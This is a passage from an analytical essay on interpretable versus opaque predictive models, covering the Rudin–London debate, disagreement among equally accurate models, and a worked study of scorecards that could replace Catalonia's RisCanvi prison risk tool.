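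|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 18% | 39% | 55% |
| German credit | 11% | 27% | 27% |
| Adult | 63% | 75% | 81% |
| Default Credit | 29% | 54% | 58% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 39% | 60% | 62% |

The Adult figures are high partly because that version of the data has only six features. Ley and colleagues also left out two common training techniques that might have made the networks more alike, so ordinary networks may conflict less. But they varied only the starting weights, and different training data or model types could produce more conflict.

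More data should help as well. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, took the three best types of model for each of five data sets and trained them on samples of increasing size. With fewer than 128 cases, the SHAP explanations varied widely. On three of the data sets, the explanations moved steadily towards a consensus as the samples grew. This was partly guaranteed, because the consensus was the average of the same models' explanations at the largest sample size.

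On the German credit data, which has 1,000 cases, agreement with the consensus was higher for very small samples than for medium-sized ones, although the models predicted badly at every sample size. Agreement on explanations, like agreement on predictions, doesn't show that they are right. Averaging four networks gives an applicant a more stable list of reasons, but the average is even harder to follow than one network, and she doesn't learn that the reasons for refusing her differed among the four networks.

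Conflicting explanations therefore strengthen Rudin's case against relying on post-hoc explanations. They don't yet favour interpretable models, because an exact account of a scorecard also describes only that scorecard. Rudin herself says that a feature's importance in a purely predictive model doesn't show that it causes the outcome.

### London's case for tested reliability

The philosopher Alex John London thinks careful testing can justify a medical model better than an explanation can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. But treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would keep cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong.

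If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can follow it, more patients will get the wrong diagnosis. London argues that unless other benefits to patients make up for that, a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice". He would have regulators approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs. Its developers would have to test it on varied data and compare it with standard care in trials, and hospitals would have to keep checking it afterwards.

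London and Rudin disagree less than they seem to, because Rudin's first rule applies only when the interpretable model performs equally well, and choosing it then causes no additional deaths. They disagree more about what to do when it performs slightly worse, and about how much anyone gains from being able to follow a model's calculation. London worries that doctors who can read a model will mistake its statistical associations for causes and act on them.

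Supporters and opponents of requiring interpretable models can both cite a study of pneumonia patients by Rich Caruana and colleagues. The team found that their most accurate model, a neural network, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma than for others. Hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowers their risk. The team preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

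London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under current practice, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is true, but somebody has to realise that the two tasks differ. An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the difference, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A trial might reveal it, but patients could die as a result. A doctor who sees a negative weight for asthma can question it before any test or trial, but only if it looks odd to her. She would probably miss a misleading weight that looked plausible.

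The comparison with drugs also has a weak point. Old aspirin trials apply to new tablets because every tablet contains the same molecule, but test results for one network may not apply to a retrained version. London does ask for repeated testing, but that makes his reliability standard harder to meet than his examples suggest.

Other writers on medicine take positions in between. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings and to combine its output with a clinician's judgement. He considers interpretability by design more promising than post-hoc explanation or trust based on a record of reliability. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black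 boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

Doctors and judges can't fully explain their decisions either. London points out that a clinician may not be able to describe how she weighs a patient's age, sex and other illnesses, and that people often make up their reasons afterwards. If society accepts this from people, demanding more of a model may seem unfair.

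One reply is that this demand is easier to meet for a model, since a developer can often build a scorecard but nobody can redesign a doctor's brain to be readable. A model that misjudges young defendants also affects every court that uses it, while a judge with the same flaw affects one courtroom. And a defendant's lawyer can tell the judge a new fact, but a fixed model can't consider anything outside its inputs.

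The objection to requiring interpretable models is stronger when no good interpretable model exists. Suppose an opaque model misses 5% of tumours and radiologists miss 8%. A ban on opaque models would leave patients with the radiologists' decisions, which are less accurate and hardly any easier to inspect. A regulator should therefore compare the opaque model with whatever would replace it, whether that is another model or a person.

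### Do readable models help people catch errors?

The second step of Rudin's argument holds only if people who can follow a model will notice its mistakes. Experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cast doubt on this. People used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

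This is consistent with the experience with the manholes. The New York engineers knew the equipment and worked on the records for years, while the people in the experiments were judging one apartment after another. Readable models may help developers and auditors, who have time to look for mistakes, more than they help a loan officer with ten minutes per file. If so, a rule that puts a scorecard in front of the loan officer will catch few errors unless somebody also has the job of checking the scorecard.

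### Secrecy and cost

Developers also have reason to resist interpretable models because a company can't easily charge for each prediction if customers can calculate it themselves. Rudin considers this the main obstacle to such models and sees no way around it except policy. She concedes that a rule applied too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would help. Interpretable models can also take more computation and expertise to build, though she thinks a flawed model costs more when the stakes are high.

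Companies also argue that people would game a published model. Rudin answers that in a well-designed model, the way to get a better score is to become a better risk. That works for features like missed payments, but less well for the number of recent credit inquiries, which an applicant can lower by waiting a few months without becoming any more likely to repay. If several models are equally accurate, though, the lender can publish one that relies on features that are hard to game.

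Secrecy and complexity are separate problems. A company could show a simple model to a regulator or a defendant's lawyer and still keep it from competitors. That would protect some of its income, although outside researchers couldn't check the model.

### Interpretable models can disagree too

Rudin gives a second interpretable model for predicting arrest, a scorecard. It adds one point each for having two or more prior arrests, having any arrest under a local ordinance, and being 18–24, and subtracts one for being 40 or over. A 30-year-old man with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, scores two points, which means a 73.1% risk of arrest. The three-part rule predicts no arrest for the same man because he has too few prior offences.

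The two models aren't strictly comparable, since the scorecard predicts over three years and the rule over two. But comparable models also disagree about individuals. The small decision trees that Frohnapfel and colleagues listed for the COMPAS data gave conflicting predictions for about half of the people, so a court that required a small tree would still have to choose which one to use. Readable models can also give conflicting reasons, as logistic regression and the additive risk model did on the FICO data.

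Rudin accepts that when several predictive models perform about equally well, choosing the best one requires further guidance from experts. She considers this an advantage, because experts can add requirements without losing accuracy. In her 2026 keynote, she proposed that algorithms routinely return all models that are good enough, as TreeFARMS does for small decision trees, and let users choose.

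People can contest the choice of model when the model is interpretable. Anyone who reads the three-part rule can see that it predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The man's lawyer can object to the use of sex and ask for an equally accurate rule without it. Rudin lists sex as an optional input, so such a rule may well exist. If the score were opaque, the lawyer might never learn that sex affected it.

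But publishing one readable model doesn't reveal that others existed. The man of 30 can check that the scorecard gives him two points, but he may not know that another model would have predicted no arrest. To contest the choice, he needs to know which models the court compared and why it preferred this one. A deployer can record this information for opaque models too, though readers would find the reasons harder to judge.

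### What each side would have to show

Someone who wants to require interpretable models for a certain kind of decision should build one and compare it with the best opaque model on new cases, after deciding how large a difference in accuracy to tolerate. They should also show that reading the model helps people fix mistakes. For example, two teams could receive the same records with planted errors, one team with a readable model and the other with an opaque model and post-hoc explanations. If the first team found more of the errors and ended up with better predictions, that would support Rudin's second step far better than a single project can.

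Anyone who defends an opaque model should show that it makes fewer of the errors that matter most than a carefully tuned interpretable model, and that it still does so with new patients and new equipment. If the two perform equally well, there needs to be another reason to use the opaque one, and wanting to keep selling its predictions is a poor reason when a defendant's freedom depends on them.

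The case for requiring interpretable models is already fairly strong for predicting rearrest, because a three-part rule did about as well as COMPAS. The question is harder for mammograms. In the keynote, Rudin described a widely used opaque model that predicts breast cancer years in advance. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast, and used those differences to build a much simpler model that performed "nearly as well". Before switching, a hospital would need to know how many more cancers the simpler model would miss.

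## A worked case: recidivism scores in Catalonia's prisons

Singh and Castillo studied a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia use. They built simple scorecards that could replace it, found 78 that were nearly tied, and proposed a rule for cases where the 78 disagree about a prisoner.

### The tool and its uses

The tool, RisCanvi, has been in use since 2009. Catalonia's 13 prisons held 9,583 people in September 2026 (Castaño, 2026, *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%*). When a prisoner in Spain applies for parole or an open regime, a team of prison staff writes a report for the judge. In Catalonia, RisCanvi supplies part of that report (Pascual, 2021, El País). Staff also use its results to plan rehabilitation.

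Staff record 43 risk factors for a full assessment. Twenty are static, such as the age when the person's criminal activity began. The other 23 are dynamic factors, such as drug abuse or level of education, which can change. To predict reoffending in general, a logistic regression turns the factors into a score, and two cut-offs divide the scores into low, medium and high risk. Staff are supposed to repeat the assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found that most prisoners waited longer between assessments.

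*Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia for the Catalan government, found that nobody had updated the regression's weights or cut-offs since May 2017. Dribia also found no record of how the developers had trained the model. The government would therefore struggle to give the kind of documented reason for choosing this model that Black and colleagues ask for.

Staff can overrule the score, but that doesn't always protect the prisoner. Singh and Castillo cite press reports that prosecutors have used the original high score to oppose release even after staff had lowered it and explained why.

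### Working out who reoffended

Singh and Castillo used the Catalan Justice Department's definition of reoffending. A person reoffends if, within five years of release, they commit a crime that sends them back to prison. Returning to prison isn't enough by itself, because courts can be so slow that a person returns to serve a sentence for something they did before their first term. Checking by hand whether each return meets the definition takes a long time, which is one reason RisCanvi often lacks recent training data.

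They wrote a program that applies the legal rules automatically. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Go through every case in the person's record, ignoring those linked to the sentence they have just finished.
2. If a case ended in a conviction, find the first crime in it that the person committed after release. If it led to preventive detention, take the date of detention.
3. Label the person a reoffender if the earliest of these dates falls within five years of release.

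Researchers at the Justice Department checked random samples of the labels and explained any mistakes. Singh and Castillo revised the program until it made none. It then reproduced the department's labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. The finished data set covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data covers. Overall, 39% of the people reoffended. The rate was 50% for those under 30 and 36% for those 30 or over.

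These labels are better than the rearrest records used with COMPAS, because many arrests don't lead to a conviction and police arrest some groups more often than others. They still miss unsolved crimes.

### Scorecards that progress can't make worse

In the new scorecards, each factor has a value of 0, 0.5 or 1, with higher values meaning more risk. Each scorecard multiplies each value by a whole-number weight (0 to 9, 25, 50 or 100), adds up the results and adds a constant. If the total is above zero, it predicts that the person will reoffend.

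Suppose a scorecard has a constant of −5 and gives four points for drug dependence, three for criminal friends and two for lack of family support. A prisoner with all three problems scores 4, so the scorecard predicts reoffending. If he overcomes his drug dependence, his score falls to 0 and the prediction changes.

None of the weights can be negative, so progress on a dynamic factor can never raise anyone's score. Singh and Castillo say this ensures that progress lowers the score, which is slightly too strong, because a prisoner who earns a diploma gets the same score as before if the weight for education is zero. The requirement seems to do little harm to predictive performance. Singh's (2025) master's thesis on the same tool, *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, found that performance was preserved.

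Singh and Castillo searched for scorecards in two steps, both using mixed-integer programming. They first looked for the lowest balanced error, which is the average of the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged (false positives) and the share of reoffenders missed (false negatives). Balanced accuracy is one minus this error, so random guessing scores 50%. Then, among all scorecards within a set tolerance of the first result, they looked for the one that treated groups most equally. They measured the largest gap between any two groups in each error rate and tried to shrink the larger of the two gaps.

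The groups are based on age, sex and nationality. The largest gap in an error rate between any two groups is always the highest rate minus the lowest, so the solver doesn't have to compare every pair. With eight groups, one subtraction for each error rate replaces 28 comparisons.

### How the models did on people released in 2019

The training data included everyone released from 2010 to 2014, plus those released from 2015 to 2018 who had already reoffended. The test set was the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% reoffended within five years. For comparison, Singh and Castillo also trained CatBoost, the boosted-tree program that Dribia had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi. The last row of the table is for their rule, which gives each person the lowest of their 78 scorecard scores.

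| Model | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed | Largest group gap, false positives (points) | Largest group gap, false negatives (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Boosted trees | 70.7% | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Single scorecard | 70.0% | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 | 5.9 |
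| Lowest of 78 scorecards | 70.6% | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 | 5.9 |

RisCanvi has the best plain accuracy, but a model that predicted no reoffending for anyone would have been correct about 71% of the time. RisCanvi's accuracy is high mainly because it flags so few people, and it misses five out of six reoffenders.

RisCanvi's low balanced accuracy is partly due to the cut-off. Dribia calculated the error rates in two ways, using people released in 2015. With only "high" counted as a prediction of reoffending, RisCanvi missed 81% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 6% of the others, which gives a balanced accuracy of 56%. With "medium" counted as well, it missed 63% and wrongly flagged 17%, which gives 60%. Singh and Castillo's figures appear to use the first cut-off, so a lower one would probably have narrowed the gap, but it wouldn't have closed it. On AUC, which doesn't depend on a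 cut-off, Dribia got 0.62 for RisCanvi and 0.69 for boosted trees.

The scorecard scored 0.7 points below the boosted trees. With 1,881 people, the margin of error on either figure is about two points, so the gap is not evidence that the scorecard is less accurate. This weakens the case for replacing RisCanvi with a model that nobody can follow, and supports Rudin's claim about noisy problems on one more data set.

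The evidence for the fairness search is weaker. On the training data, the ordinary scorecards had a 30-point gap between groups in false positives. But on the 2019 releases, their average gaps were only 2.5 points in false positives and 5.9 in false negatives, and the search reduced the larger gap only to about 5 points. The 0.5-point gap in the last row also can't be very precise. Only 655 of the 17,542 releases were women, so the test set probably included about 70, and one more false alarm among them would raise their false-positive rate by two points or more.

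### How often 78 scorecards agree

Singh and Castillo ran the search from ten random starting points. At a tolerance of one percentage point, they kept every scorecard whose group gap was close to the smallest found, which left 78. Any of these would have been a reasonable choice, yet their weights for both static and dynamic factors varied widely.

Their predictions varied much less. Two scorecards drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. The 9% disagreement is all about the other 30% or so, which means two scorecards disagree about one of those people roughly 30% of the time, as they would if the 78 split 64 to 14. Most disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cut-off.

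To judge whether 91% is high, Singh and Castillo worked out the lowest average agreement that a set of models could have. Suppose $r$ of $K$ models are wrong about some person. Each wrong model disagrees with each right one, so $r(K-r)$ pairs disagree. The models' error rates fix the average value of $r$, and disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible, so that about the same number of models are wrong about everyone. If $\bar L$ is the average error rate, $\mu = K\bar L$ is the average number of models wrong about a person, and $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\mu$, then

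$$\text{average self-consistency} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mu(K-\mu) - \delta(1-\delta)}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

We can check the bound on the four linear classifiers with 25% error from the 100-case example. Here $K = 4$, $\mu = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, so the bound is $1 - 3/6 = 50\%$. Their self-consistency was 0.5 in every case, so they disagreed as much as that error rate allows.

For 78 models, assume an average error of 30%. Then $\mu = 23.4$ and $\delta = 0.4$, and the bound is

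$$1 - \frac{23.4 \times 54.6 - 0.24}{3003} \approx 57\%.$$

If two scorecards each had an error of 35%, about that of the single scorecard, and their errors were independent, they would agree on 54% of people. They actually agree on 91% because they are mostly wrong about the same people. At 30% error and 9% disagreement, both are wrong about 25.5% of people, which is 85% of each one's errors.

The bound is useful because a developer can calculate it before training any models. But it describes an extreme case that few real models come near, so beating it comfortably isn't much of an achievement. It also applies only to the average, so some prisoners may still have 39 scorecards on each side.

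### Why the agreement may be overstated

The 91% is much higher than the self-consistency that Cooper and colleagues found for many people in the COMPAS data using random forests. Singh and Castillo suggest that one reason is that their scorecards had to meet two extra requirements, no negative weights and small gaps between groups, which ruled out many models that might have disagreed. If they are right, sensible requirements can reduce arbitrariness, but to show this, someone would have to build an unconstrained pool from the same records and compare the two.

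Singh and Castillo also trained all 78 scorecards on data from the same people. If they had resampled the releases, as Frohnapfel and colleagues did with their data, the scorecards would probably have agreed less.

They also stopped the solver before it had proved that it had found the best scorecard. It ran for four hours from each starting point in the first step and two hours for each tolerance in the second. Most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes, so the scorecards are probably decent. But "within one point of the best" means within one point of the best scorecard found. If a much better one exists, some of the 78 don't belong in the Rashomon set, and the search may have missed others that do.

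Singh and Castillo acknowledge that their result describes only what their procedure produced. Researchers would have to search separately for each person, as Marx and colleagues did on COMPAS, to rule out an equally good scorecard that would have decided that person's case differently.

### Giving each person the lowest score

When the scorecards conflict about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest score. Under this rule, a person counts as low risk unless all 78 scorecards predict reoffending.

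Their legal argument starts from *favor rei*, the principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. Article 67 of Spain's 1979 prison law requires a final report on each prisoner with a "probability judgment" about future behaviour. Because the law requires a probability, they argue, some doubt is unavoidable, and the prisoner should get the benefit of it. They add that prisoners usually can't see how a model calculates their score, so they can't find the equally good model that would have helped them. Applying the rule identifies that model without the prisoner having to appeal.

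The rule has practical advantages too. Unlike an ensemble's result, each result comes from one scorecard that a person can check. Two prisoners with identical records always get the same result, whereas a lottery could treat them differently. And because a prisoner's progress can't raise any of the 78 scores, it can't raise the lowest one.

The step from Article 67 to the lowest score is the weak part of the argument. The lowest of 78 estimates is deliberately biased downward, so it isn't the best estimate of a probability. A report could instead give the judge a typical score, show how much the scorecards disagree, and leave the judge to apply *favor rei*. The principle also developed for deciding whether someone committed a past crime, whereas in a parole decision part of the harm from a mistake falls on other people.

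Of the 1,881 people released in 2019, about 550 reoffended and 1,340 didn't. A single scorecard would have wrongly flagged about 570 people and missed about 90 reoffenders. The lowest-score rule would have wrongly flagged about 370 and missed about 170, which is about 200 fewer false alarms and 80 more missed reoffenders. Whether that is worth it depends on what crimes those 80 committed, but a theft and a killing have the same label in the data if both led to prison.

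The lowest-score rule is stricter than RisCanvi. If only "high" counts as a flag, RisCanvi would have wrongly flagged about 70 people and missed about 460 reoffenders. Switching to the lowest-score rule would mean about 300 more false alarms and 290 fewer misses. A prisoner who would not have reoffended would be five times as likely to be flagged as he is now.

### Whether the rule needs 78 models

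The lowest-score rule had the best balanced accuracy of the methods Singh and Castillo compared, which included an ensemble, a random choice of model and a highest-score rule. But it beat the single scorecard by only 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. It mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. A single scorecard with a higher cut-off would do that too, but Singh and Castillo didn't include one in the comparison.

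There is reason to think it would have done about as well. The ordinary scorecards wrongly flagged 26% of non-reoffenders in the training data but 43% in 2019, so by then their cut-off was too low, and any method that flagged fewer people would have helped. On the training data, where the cut-off was about right, the lowest-score rule had a balanced accuracy of 73.6%, compared with 75.8% for the single scorecard.

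Singh and Castillo trace part of the rule's success to missing labels. Nobody can be labelled a non-reoffender until five years after release, so all 1,958 training cases from 2015 to 2018 were reoffenders. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had reoffended, compared with 29% in the test set. Balanced error corrects for the difference in numbers by giving both classes equal weight, but the missing labels can still distort how risky a factor appears. If staff began recording drug abuse more thoroughly in 2015, for example, it would seem a stronger sign of reoffending than it is, because every recent prisoner in the training data reoffended. Singh and Castillo tried leaving these cases out and got less accurate models. They consider missing labels unavoidable when predicting reoffending, and they are right that any up-to-date training set will have this gap. Still, the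 rule's advantage could shrink or grow with the next batch of releases.

Adding a scorecard to the pool can lower a person's lowest score but never raise it, so whoever controls the search can make the rule more lenient by running it longer. A prison service that adopted the rule would have to fix the pool in advance. It would also need a common scale if it wanted to keep the low, medium and high levels, because three points on one scorecard may not mean the same risk as three points on another.

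### Decisions that give help

Singh and Castillo recommend the lowest score for punitive decisions, where an estimate that is too high harms the prisoner. But RisCanvi also informs decisions about treatment. It follows a model of rehabilitation in which people at higher risk get more intensive treatment, so a low score can help a prisoner get parole but also keep him off a programme he needs.

The problem is clearest for self-harm, which RisCanvi predicts with a separate formula. If 77 of 78 models rated a prisoner as likely to hurt himself and one didn't, using the lowest score could leave him without help. For that decision, the highest score would be safer, as long as the prison responds with support and not isolation.

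A prison could use the lowest score for parole and a different one for treatment, but it would have to keep the two scores separate. If prosecutors already quote scores that staff have overruled, they could quote the higher treatment score too. Singh and Castillo would rather not use RisCanvi to choose treatment at all and want separate models for that, because a model that predicts who will reoffend under present conditions doesn't show whom a programme would help.
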